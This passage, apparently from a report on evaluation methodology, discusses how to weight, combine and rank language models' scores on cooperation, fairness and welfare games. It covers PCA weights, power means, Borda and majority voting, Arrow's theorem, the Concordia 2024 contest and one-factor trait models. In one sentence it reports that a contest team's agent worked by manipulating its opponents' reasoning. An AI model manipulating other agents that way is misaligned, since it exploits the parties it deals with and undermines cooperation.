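A high correlation doesn't prove double counting, though. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that are online and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but one can still argue that they measure different aspects of adopting the internet and that both deserve full weight. The same goes for games. The variants of the prisoner's dilemma are included to distinguish a model that cooperates in a mild version and defects in a harsh one from a model that does the same thing in both. It is probably reasonable to average the four variants into a single score for the index and list them separately in the profile.

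### Asking people

Weights can also come from people's judgement. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides a fixed number of points, say 100, among the measures. The handbook advises using it for at most 10 to 12 measures, because experts find longer lists too hard. That limit rules out weighting 38 games this way, but not eight categories or the three measures in the running example.

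This method suits the question because how much cooperation to trade for fairness depends on a person's values. But people hold different values, and averaging their answers can hide that. Suppose three experts each give 60 points to a different measure and 20 to each of the other two. The averaged weights are equal and put A narrowly first, even though only one of the three experts would have ranked A first. An index that relies on experts should publish each expert's weights and the ranking they lead to, as well as the average.

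The choice of panel also affects the weights. Economists may care most about the total payoff, while people who will have to deal with the agents may care more about getting a fair share. Public opinion polls are another option, and a fairly cheap one according to the handbook, but most people would need the games explained to them first.

### Letting the data decide

Principal component analysis calculates the weights from the models' scores, so nobody has to pick them by hand. Its simplest version standardises the measures and finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If models that cooperate more also tend to be fairer and to raise the total payoff, all three measures get positive weights, and the component can serve as a measure of whatever they share.

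In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) object that these weights have nothing to do with what the index's designers value. A large difference between models needn't be important. *What has Happened to Job Quality in Britain?* recalculates one index of job quality under several weightings. One of them gives more weight to the aspects of work where few people do badly, which is nearly the opposite logic. Applied to games, that rule would penalise a model most for failing where nearly every other model behaves well.

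The first component can also make double counting worse. Suppose the four prisoner's dilemma variants gave identical results, and the other six cooperation games were unrelated to them and to each other. The first component would then put all its weight on the four variants.

When measures conflict, some weights can be negative. In the three-model table, every pair of measures has a negative correlation, and the first principal component has weights of about 0.54 for cooperation, −0.78 for fairness and 0.33 for welfare, so a model would lower its index by becoming fairer. Reversing all the signs is equally valid mathematically, but then cooperation and welfare count against a model. Three models are far too few for a real analysis, but the same can happen with many models if the measures conflict.

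More elaborate versions keep several components, but they also involve choices. The OECD handbook gives an example with eight indicators of technology in 23 countries. It keeps four components, which cover 87 per cent of the variation, and bases each indicator's weight on how strongly it is related to them. The indicator for universities gets a weight of 0.16 with one standard method of extracting the components and 0.02 with another, so the data alone don't determine the weights. Deriving weights from components seems the weakest way to choose them for an index meant to express what counts as good behaviour.

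Another way to use data is to choose the weights that best predict something outside the index. *Benchmarking alcohol policy based on stringency and impact* starts with weights of 1 to 5, based on evidence of how well each type of regulation works. The researchers then tried all 19,683 combinations in which each weight was one higher, one lower or unchanged, and kept the one whose index correlated most strongly with recorded alcohol consumption per person. The weights of a prosociality index could be chosen to predict, for example, how well groups of agents complete shared work. This would require an outcome that people accept as a test of prosociality. It would also require results for many models, because with 25 models and thousands of combinations, some weights would fit well by luck.

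### Weights for a particular use

Buyers could also set their own weights to suit the job, so the same games would give each buyer a different index. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) calls the set of weightings that users may ask for a "weight family". A family with only one weighting gives an ordinary ranking, while one with every possible weighting lets users set any exchange rate between scores. An index could also allow something in between, such as any weighting that gives fairness at least 20 per cent.

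Letting users choose the weights leaves the value judgement to the people affected by the result. But a regulator can't easily set a pass mark on an index that changes with the user, and every developer can advertise the weights that favour its own model.

Weights for a narrow use may also be unreliable if they come from little data. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of commercial writing, fits separate weights for each kind of task. Its developers resampled the test questions 300 times and refitted the weights. The same group of abilities kept the largest weight in every listed category except user reviews, the only category with a single task. A buyer who fits weights to one game would probably have the same problem.

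### Stated weight and actual influence

People tend to read weights as a statement of how much each measure matters to the result. That is often wrong, because a measure's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it and how it moves with the other measures. The variance of the index, which is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, shows why:

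variance of index = *c*²V(coop) + *f*²V(fair) + *w*²V(welf) + 2*cf* Cov(coop, fair) + 2*cw* Cov(coop, welf) + 2*fw* Cov(fair, welf)

V is the variance of a measure. Cov is the covariance of two measures, which is positive if models that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. A measure on which all models score the same has zero variance and zero covariance with every other measure, so it can't affect the ranking, however large its weight.

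In the three-model table, the variances are 0.060 for cooperation, 0.042 for fairness and 0.027 for welfare. The covariances are all negative, and with equal weights they cancel about 97 per cent of the sum of the variances, so the three models score within 0.05 of each other on the equal-weight index. The remaining differences mostly follow cooperation, where the models differ most. The index has a correlation of 0.98 with cooperation, −0.43 with fairness and −0.54 with welfare. Equal weights therefore rank the models in the same order as cooperation alone, and fairer models tend to score lower.

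Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. They measure influence by the squared correlation between each measure and the index. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, the influence is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. The dean can correct this by standardising the measures. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66 even after standardising, compared with 0.23 for publications.

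The same could easily happen with games. Affonso found that trust varied across models in much the same way as cooperation. If fairness didn't follow the same pattern, an index that weighted cooperation, trust and fairness equally would mostly reflect the first two, even if the scores were standardised.

Published indices also have components whose influence doesn't match their weight. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examined the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries run their oil, gas and mining industries. The index's developers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and each of the other three components 0.2. But reporting practices had only 0.30 of the total influence, barely more than the 0.28 for safeguards and quality controls. In the Good Country Index, seven components each have a weight of 0.143,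 but their shares of the influence range from 0.017 for peace and security to 0.235 for culture and for world order.

Adjusting the weights until each measure has the intended influence may require a negative weight, because two strongly correlated measures can hardly have very different influence otherwise. In the Resource Governance Index, safeguards would need a weight of −0.46, so better safeguards would lower a country's score. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places.

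For a prosociality index, it is probably better to set the weights as exchange rates between measures than to make each measure's influence match its weight. If all models are about equally fair, fairness should have little effect on their order. A measure's influence also changes whenever somebody adds a model, whereas an exchange rate can stay fixed for years. Each measure's correlation with the index should be published next to its weight. A negative correlation, like the two above, is a warning. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the Sustainable Society Index, which concluded that its developers should present negatively correlated measures side by side instead of combining them. For games, this would mean publishing a profile of each model's scores on the separate measures.

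### How far the weights can move

Since no set of weights is clearly right, it helps to know how much they can change before the order does. For two models, this takes only some algebra. The difference between A and B is

A − B = 0.30*c* − 0.50*f* + 0.25*w*

so A is ahead when 0.30*c* + 0.25*w* is greater than 0.50*f*. Because the weights add up to 1, *w* can be replaced by 1 − *c* − *f*, which gives

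0.05*c* + 0.25 > 0.75*f*

*f* < 1/3 + *c*/15

A beats B if fairness has less than 33.3 per cent of the weight, however the rest is divided, and loses to B if fairness has more than 37.5 per cent. In between, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between cooperation and welfare. Equal weights put A first, but raising fairness from 33.3 to 36 per cent, and taking the difference equally from the other two measures, is enough to put B first.

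The same steps show that A beats C when *c* > (1 + *f*)/5, and B beats C when 7*c* + 6*f* > 4. All three models tie when cooperation has about 27 per cent of the weight, fairness 35 per cent and welfare 38 per cent.

When a score combines more measures, it is easier to try many weightings by computer. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that predict how a scene changes as hands act in it, has six equally weighted categories. Its developers varied each weight from half to one and a half times its normal value and recalculated the ranking for 88,913 combinations. The overall leader was stable, and no model moved more than three places.

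Under the same limits, each weight in the three-model table can range from 16.7 to 50 per cent. If every permitted weighting is equally likely, A comes first in 51 per cent of cases, B in 34 per cent and C in 15 per cent. Without any limits, the figures are 42, 33 and 25 per cent. A leads most often either way, but calling it "the most prosocial model" would leave out how often B or C comes first.

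Some rankings change much less when the weights change. *FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on financial tasks by averaging nine metrics. It tests the ranking by dropping each metric in turn, giving the two families of metrics equal weight, and replacing the average with the median. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was never below 0.974. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so at most one pair switched order in any comparison.

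This is probably because a capable model does well on most metrics of a task like that, so changing the weights makes little difference. An index builder can't count on this for prosociality, because a model can raise its cooperation score by accepting unfair outcomes.

### Comparisons that need no weights

If one model dominates another, no choice of weights can reverse their order. The difference between their indices is the sum of each weight times the difference on that measure, and no term in that sum can be negative. The two can tie only if every measure on which they differ has a weight of zero. B dominates model D from the previous section (0.50, 0.50 and 0.10), so B is ahead under any weights.

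But dominance may leave most pairs unranked. D is fairer than A and more cooperative than C, so dominance ranks only one of the six pairs among the four models. If contributing tokens and ordering the cheap dish count as prosocial, dominance ranks 10 of the 21 pairs among the seven GAMA-Bench models in the table above. Qwen-2-72B dominates every other model except LLaMA-3.1-8B, which contributed far more but ordered the costly dish more often.

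Each added measure makes it less likely that one model dominates another, because the weaker model may score higher on that measure. If scores on different measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two models dominates the other would be 1/2 with two measures, 1/4 with three, 1/128 with eight, and about 1 in 137 billion with 38 games. Real scores are often related, so the true chances are likely to be higher, but comparing models on 38 games would still leave most of them unranked.

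Dominance is also sensitive to noise. A model that scores clearly higher than another in 37 games but 0.01 lower in the 38th doesn't dominate it. The nine frontier models Affonso tested played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so a gap that small would mean very little. An index builder can treat gaps below some threshold as ties, but then has to choose the threshold.

People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on limits, and those limits can settle some rankings. Suppose they agree that cooperation should count at least as much as either of the other measures. That is enough to put A ahead of C. If they also agree that fairness should have no more than a third of the weight, A is ahead of B as well. They would then all rank A first, even if they disagree about whether B or C comes second.

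## Combining the scores by averages, products, minimums or votes

In a weighted average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Compensation is the extent to which a rule allows this, and it ranges from none to unlimited. In the three-model table, changing the rule can move A from first place to last, even with equal weights and no rescaling.

### Averages, products and minimums

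The arithmetic mean is the weighted average with equal weights:

arithmetic mean = (cooperation + fairness + welfare) / 3

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, meaning that a model can offset a 0.10 loss on fairness with a 0.10 gain on cooperation, however unfair it already is. This is why model A can come first with a fairness score of only 0.20. *Vote'n'Rank* questions whether strong results on one task should make up for weak results on another at all.

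Whether an average is suitable probably depends on who is harmed when the agent scores low. If the same people deal with the agent in every kind of situation, and their gains in one can make up for their losses in another, an average describes fairly well how they do overall. But if the agent meets different people each time, someone it treats badly is no better off because it cooperated with someone else.

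The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root:

geometric mean = (cooperation × fairness × welfare)^(1/3)

The geometric mean lets a gain in one score partly compensate for a fall in another, because it depends on the proportional change in each. If model A's fairness score rose from 0.20 to 0.21, that 5 per cent gain would offset a fall in its cooperation score from 0.90 to about 0.86. With the arithmetic mean, it would offset a fall only to 0.89.

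The minimum is the lowest of the three scores, so a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.583 | 0.489 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.567 | 0.552 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.533 | 0.493 | 0.30 |
| Order | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, C, A |

B wins under the second and third rules because it has no very low score. All three rules belong to one family, the power mean:

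power mean = ((cooperation^*p* + fairness^*p* + welfare^*p*) / 3)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. A scores higher than B only when *p* is above about 0.77, so even a mild limit on how much high scores can make up for low ones puts B first.

Real rankings can also change with the type of mean. *Vote'n'Rank* compared the two means on two collections of language tests, using 30 systems for GLUE and 22 for SuperGLUE. On each collection, the seven best systems were the same under both means, but Kendall's tau between the full rankings was only 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE.

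A clear advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying a measure by a constant doesn't change the ranking. In the dictator game, for example, a perfect score could require giving everything away instead of splitting evenly. That would halve every score as long as no model gives more than half, and the ranking by geometric mean would stay the same. The ranking by arithmetic mean can change. Halving the fairness scores in the three-model table leaves A at 0.55 and puts B and C level at 0.45.

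The geometric mean is very sensitive to where zero is. After min-max scaling, A, B and C each have a 0 on one measure, so all three would have a geometric mean of 0. Z-scores can't be used because some are negative. Small differences near zero also have a large effect. A rise in cooperation from 1.5 to 3 per cent, which could easily be noise, raises the index by 26 per cent, the same as a rise from 40 to 80 per cent.

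The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries' health, education and income, had a similar problem. In 2010 the programme replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put far too little value on longer lives in poor countries. When a country's income score is close to zero, a small increase in income raises that score by a large proportion, so it can outweigh a fall in life expectancy. He accepted that the index should limit compensation, but argued that a different formula could limit it without such odd trade-offs, and that the index's designers should state the trade-offs openly.

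The same would happen in a prosociality index. Suppose a model scores 0.05 for cooperation and 0.80 for fairness. If its cooperation score rises to 0.06, its fairness score can fall to 0.67 without lowering the geometric mean of the two. Anyone who chooses the geometric mean to penalise unfair models should therefore check its effect on models that are fair but rarely cooperate.

The minimum avoids such trade-offs but ignores most of the data. It also becomes less reliable as the number of games grows, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. For example, if a model's true score were 0.60 in each of 38 games and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 0.10, its lowest measured score would average about 0.39. The problem is much smaller with three measures that each summarise many games.

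### Pass marks

A pass mark is a fixed level that a model has to reach on a measure. An index builder can count how many pass marks each model reaches, or require all of them and rank the qualifying models by their arithmetic mean. Under the second method, a high score on one measure cannot make up for failing another, but it can offset a lower passing score. This method may suit regulators, who need a pass mark for certification anyway.

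The disadvantage is that a small difference in score near the mark can decide whether a model passes. If the mark is 0.50, a model that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, although a second run of the games might reverse the result. A simple count also ignores any improvement that doesn't cross a mark.

A softer version measures how far each score falls short of a target, which *Vote'n'Rank* sets at 0.95 in one of its rules. A system gets no credit for exceeding the target on a task, so outstanding results can't offset poor ones. On GLUE, this rule's ranking had a Kendall's tau of −0.08 with the ranking by arithmetic mean, so the two were practically unrelated overall, although both put the same system first.

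### Counting ranks and counting wins

Voting rules use only the order of the models on each measure, not the size of their scores. The measures count as voters and the models as candidates. In the Borda count, a model gets one point on each measure for every model it beats, and its index is its total points. Ranking the models by their average rank gives the same order.

Borda allows full compensation, but it is based on ranks instead of scores. Ranking one place higher on cooperation makes up for ranking one place lower on fairness, whether the gap in scores is 0.01 or 0.50. In the three-model table, each model comes first once, second once and last once, so each gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points.

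A fourth model can break this tie, even if it has no chance of winning. Model E below scores lower than A on every measure, and model F scores lower than B on every measure:

| Model added | Cooperation | Fairness | Welfare | Borda points | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A 6, B 5, C 5, E 2 | A |
| F | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A 5, B 6, C 5, F 2 | B |

All three original models beat E on fairness and welfare, so each gains two points. Only A also beats E on cooperation, so A gains a third point. Adding F gives B the same advantage, because only B is fairer than F. Nothing about A, B or C has changed in either case.

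A developer could exploit this by releasing a slightly worse copy of its own model. Adding such a copy of A would give A 6 points, C 5, B 4 and the copy 3. A copy of B or C would put that model first in the same way. Developers also often release several similar models at once without meaning to manipulate the scores. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that repeated or similar entries complicate ratings, and proposes a rating method that copies don't affect.

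*Vote'n'Rank* tested how often adding a system changes the order of the others in real rankings. It started with two randomly chosen systems on GLUE and added 28 more, one at a time. On average, the Borda ranking changed about 8 times, and the Copeland ranking, which subtracts each system's pairwise defeats from its pairwise wins, changed about 3 times. The rankings by arithmetic and geometric mean never changed, because both means calculate each system's score only from its own results.

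Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that scores higher on more measures first. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so two small wins outweigh one large loss. In the three-model table, A beats B on cooperation and welfare, B beats C on cooperation and fairness, and C beats A on fairness and welfare. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The Copeland rule, which ranks models by pairwise wins minus losses, gives a three-way tie because each model has one win and one loss.

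Weighting the measures doesn't help much either. If each of the three has less than half the weight, any two can outvote the third, so the cycle remains and the vote produces no ranking. If one has more than half, it determines every comparison, and the other two have no effect on the ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. With at least two measures and at least three models, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

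- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every measure puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how each measure orders those two, not on where it puts any other model.

Arrow's theorem is about rules that see only rankings. Means and minimums use the scores themselves, so it doesn't directly apply to them, but one can still ask which condition they fail:

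| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Borda count | The order of two models can change when a third joins. |
| Pairwise majority | It can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. |
| Elo ratings (explained below) | The order of two players can depend on results against others. |
| Arithmetic mean, geometric mean, minimum | The order of two models can change when no measure's ranking does. |
| Number of pass marks reached | A model that scores higher on every measure may only tie. |

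The property in the fourth row is arguably a strength. If B's fairness score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the models' order on each measure would stay the same, but B would overtake A on the arithmetic mean. That is reasonable if a difference of 0.10 in fairness means the same as a difference of 0.10 in cooperation. Otherwise, the means rely on a comparison that the scores don't support. With fixed reference points, adding a model still can't change the order of two others.

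Cycles and reversals also occur in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU, which tests language models with exam questions and records their accuracy, speed and length of output, among other things. In Formal Logic, for example, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of these three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

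To test for rank reversals, they ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models switched order. In High School World History, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but slower than GPT-3.5 and faster than Claude 3 Opus. It therefore pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on time but left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. Claude 3 Opus fell from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

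The count of 51 subjects makes cycles look more common than they are, because a subject counted if even one combination of three models and three metrics produced a cycle. With 22 models and six metrics, there can be about 30,000 such combinations per subject. In a separate test of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent.

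But that average includes many sets of nearly identical accuracy metrics. The ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only in 80.84 per cent of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Cycles are also more likely with more models. With three metrics, the ranking was consistent in 98 per cent of cases for sets of three models and 80 per cent for sets of nine. These results all come from tests of capability, not from games. Cycles would probably be rare among games that rank models similarly, and more common in an index that deliberately combines conflicting measures.

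Gordienko and colleagues also set out when majority rule is safe. One sufficient condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, which means the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the models are lined up by how much money they give away, a measure of generosity would rank the model that gives the most highest, while a measure of even division would rank one near the middle highest and the others lower as their giving moved away from half. With an odd number of measures and single-peaked rankings, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the first, which requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings.

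With three models, the condition holds only if at least one model never comes last. In the three-model table, every model comes last once, so the condition fails. If A's fairness score were 0.55 instead of 0.20, A would overtake C on fairness and never come last. The order on the line would then be B, A, C, and majority rule would rank A first, B second and C third.

They give two other sufficient conditions. In the first, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other. In the second, no two measures disagree about more than one pair of models. The three-model table fails both. None of the conditions is necessary, so an index builder whose data fail them can check for cycles directly. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats all the others or, if there is none, publishing a shortlist, the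 smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. If E were added to the three-model table, the shortlist would be A, B and C, with no winner among them.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) also treats tasks as voters, and covers benchmarks that average scores as well as ones that combine rankings. The more the rankings of models differed from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the benchmark's overall ranking. The trivial changes in *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for measuring this trade-off, include adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

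This evidence comes from general machine-learning benchmarks too, but the reason for it should also apply to games. If every game ranks the models the same way, the combined ranking is stable, but one game would have been enough. Games that disagree add information, but they also leave some models with totals so close that a small change can reorder them. Gordienko and colleagues' conditions don't remove this trade-off, since they hold mostly when the metrics already agree.

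### The Concordia contest

The organisers of the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, had to pick a winner based on behaviour in many social situations. The 25 teams submitted programs, called agents, that all ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared ways of directing a model rather than different models. In five text-based settings, the agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, decided whether to strike for higher wages, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. Sometimes the submitted agent controlled most of the characters, and sometimes it was in a minority among characters that the organisers had designed.

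The contest organisers described the ranking rule in two ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) said submissions would be ranked by average returns, meaning the points an agent earned for itself. The contest report by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, repeats this in an appendix, but its main text names Elo ratings as the primary method. Smith and colleagues explain that raw scores weren't comparable because the scenarios had different randomised settings.

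Elo ratings come from chess. They turn the difference between two players' ratings into an expected result:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

After each match, Elo changes a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one. A win in one scenario can therefore fully offset a loss in another, and the size of a win has no effect. Elo also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A, all three would end up with about the same rating, and the formula would predict about a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match, even though the results were certain.

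In the contest, a scoring system based on a language model gave each agent a return in every scenario. The organisers converted the returns into Elo ratings, though Smith and colleagues don't say how they decided which return counted as a win. The top five submissions then played a final round with a baseline called the rational agent, which had come 16th. The baseline's inclusion is probably why the report mentions both five and six finalists. The organisers recalculated the Elo ratings for the final round, and the top three match the official winners in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*. The announced rule used average returns, but Elo ratings based on returns seem to have decided who reached the final and who won it.

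Smith and colleagues also re-ranked the first phase under other rules. The table shows where the five submissions that reached the final would have placed. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise wins from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would create a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries also uses pairwise wins, but handles cycles by giving models a probability of being chosen. The last rule does the same but counts each run as a separate vote instead of averaging the runs first.

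| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Lotteries by run | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 4 |
| In2AI Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 | 6 |

The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the first phase, depending on the scoring rule. It would have missed the final if the organisers had selected the top five by ranked pairs. The rule mattered less in the final, where all four rules that Smith and colleagues tried gave the same top three. The agents' partners mattered more, because Megamind led the first phase under most rules but came last of the six in the final. The gaps between the leaders were also small. Megamind's first-phase lead over taehun_cgcal was 24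 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 53 per cent.

Smith and colleagues also put returns on a scale from 0 to 1 for their analysis, using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. The average agent scored 0.426. They found that ranking agents by their average scores gave nearly the same order as Elo. Similarly, according to AIcrowd, the organisers of the earlier Melting Pot contest scaled scores against the worst and best baseline agents, averaged them within each of four environments and then averaged the four results, so an environment with more scenarios didn't get more weight.

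Still, high returns are not the same as prosociality. Smith and colleagues used an agent's own returns as its cooperation score because they had designed the scenarios so that agents had to cooperate well to earn high returns. This is reasonable where gains are shared. But in the fruit market, when both merchants prefer a deal to no deal, a seller who pushes the price from three coins to four gains one coin at the buyer's expense. The seller's score rises, although the merchants together are no better off.

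The evaluation also included some uncooperative partners and chances to exploit irrational behaviour. One team said its agent worked by manipulating its opponents' reasoning. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that scores such as Elo sometimes didn't match their idea of cooperation. However, Smith and colleagues report that agents with higher returns also got better ratings on traits such as fairness and empathy. A language model assigned these ratings after reading the agents' logs, so they are fairly weak evidence.

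The Cooperative AI Foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An agent's own returns measure the first half of that definition. An index builder could measure the second half by comparing what the other players earn with the agent to what they earn with a fixed baseline in its place. An agent that raised its own returns by bargaining harder would then score lower.

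### Varying scaling, weights and rule together

Testing one choice at a time can be misleading, because the effect of one choice may depend on another. It is safer to recalculate the ranking for every combination and report how often each model takes each place. For the three-model table, a small version could use:

- three scalings: the original scores, each score divided by the best on that measure, and min-max scaling onto a range from 0.1 to 1 (to avoid zeros);
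- four weightings: equal weights, and 60 per cent for each measure in turn with 20 per cent for the other two;
- two rules: the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean.

This makes 24 combinations, with the following results:

| Model | Times first | Times second | Times third | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1–3 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1–3 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1–3 |

The original combination of equal weights, unscaled scores and an arithmetic mean put A first, but A and B are equally strong across the whole set. The minimum ignores the weights and would favour B slightly, because it puts B first under two of the scalings and gives a three-way tie under the third.

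When one measure has 60 per cent of the weight, neither the scaling nor the rule changes the order, but with equal weights both can. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean then moves A from first to last on the original scores, but doesn't change the order after min-max scaling. Testing the rule on only one of those scalings would have shown either a large effect or none. How much each choice matters relative to the others depends on how widely each is varied. If the weights were closer to equal, the scaling and the rule would affect the order more often.

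For an index with dozens of models, the builder can draw several thousand combinations of choices at random and publish the range that contains, for example, 90 per cent of each model's ranks. Each choice should be defensible, since an unreasonable scaling widens the ranges needlessly. The draws should also include measurement noise. Gordienko and colleagues did this for their majority rankings by repeatedly resampling the exam questions. Where the original ranking was consistent, its winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent. For games, the builder would resample the rounds and opponents.

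Two models' ranges can overlap even when their order is certain. If one model dominates another, it stays ahead in every combination of these scalings, weights and means, even if both move up and down relative to the other models. The builder should therefore also publish, for each pair of models, how often one finished ahead of the other.

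## Whether the games measure one trait

The methods in the last three sections produce a ranking from any set of scores, even unrelated ones. The meaning of the ranking depends on why those games are in the index. The index may estimate a latent trait, an unobserved disposition that causes a model's behaviour in all the games. Or it may be a bundle, a set of results that somebody chose because they consider each one part of prosociality.

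### A trait or a bundle

An arithmetic test estimates a single trait. Its twenty sums are a sample of the thousands the examiner could have set, and a pupil who is good at arithmetic would get most of them right, so it matters little which twenty the examiner picks. The Human Development Index, by contrast, combines health, education and income because people value each of them, and it would still be useful if the three were unrelated.

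If results in the common-pool game don't correlate with results in any other game, someone estimating a trait should drop that game, because it doesn't measure what the other games share. Someone building a bundle should keep it if they count restraint with shared resources as prosocial. If two games correlate almost perfectly, including both reduces noise in a trait index, but may count one kind of behaviour twice in a bundle.

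The games need to correlate only if the score is a trait index. The scores in the three-model table have an average correlation of about −0.5, which would make no sense if they were three measurements of one disposition, but a bundle can still combine them. Whoever builds a bundle has to justify its choice of games and their weights, and these can't be justified by correlations. A bundle summarises only the games in it, whereas a high score on a trait index predicts that the model will behave well in similar games that nobody has run yet.

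### What a single trait predicts

The standard way to express the idea of one trait is the one-factor model:

score = game's average + loading × trait + error

Each model has its own value of the trait, and each game has its own loading, which is how strongly the trait affects behaviour in that game. The error covers everything else, including noise and anything peculiar to the game. If the scores and the trait are standardised, the loading is the correlation between scores in the game and the trait, and its square is the share of the variance in those scores that the trait explains. The predicted correlation between two games is the product of their loadings. For example, games with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.30.

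With four or more games, the correlations between scores can rule out a single shared trait. If one trait explained all the correlations, the correlation between any two games would equal the product of their loadings, where a game's loading is its correlation with the trait. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.6 between the dictator game and returns in the trust game, and 0.1 for each of the other four pairs. Multiplying the first two correlations gives 0.36 for the product of all four loadings, but pairing the games differently gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the same product. No set of loadings can produce both, so the games must share more than one underlying factor.

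If the games do reflect one trait, averaging them reduces the noise. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from what the games have in common:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of games, *r* is the average correlation between them, and the scores are standardised and equally weighted. Six games with an average correlation of 0.30 have a reliability of 1.8/2.5 = 0.72. If the average correlation is 0.05, the reliability is 0.3/1.25 = 0.24, so about three-quarters of the variance in the index comes from noise and factors specific to single games. Adding games raises reliability even when they are weakly related. With 38 games, an average correlation of 0.05 gives a reliability of 0.67.

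That is also why high reliability doesn't prove that there is a single trait. Suppose the six games form two unrelated groups of three, and the games within each group have correlations of 0.75 with one another. Six of the fifteen pairs then have a correlation of 0.75 and the other nine have a correlation of zero. The average correlation is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.72, as before, although the index now averages two unrelated traits.

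McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) found something similar in an experiment with 276 people, reported in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* Participants made six decisions as dictator, six as sender in a trust game and up to six as the player who returns money. Each set of decisions had a reliability between 0.91 and 0.95. Based on the correlations between the sets, all eighteen decisions together would have a reliability of roughly 0.94.

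Yet a one-factor model fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want to be below about 0.06, was 0.163. A model with a separate factor for each role had an RMSEA of 0.034. Its three factors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63, so the roles had something in common but weren't interchangeable.

McAuliffe and colleagues then fitted a model with a general factor for what the roles share and specific factors for what they don't. This version needs one role as the reference that defines the general factor. They chose returning money in the trust game, because several norms, such as reciprocity and equality, favour doing so. The fit would have been the same with either of the other roles, so the data couldn't show which role best measures general cooperativeness.

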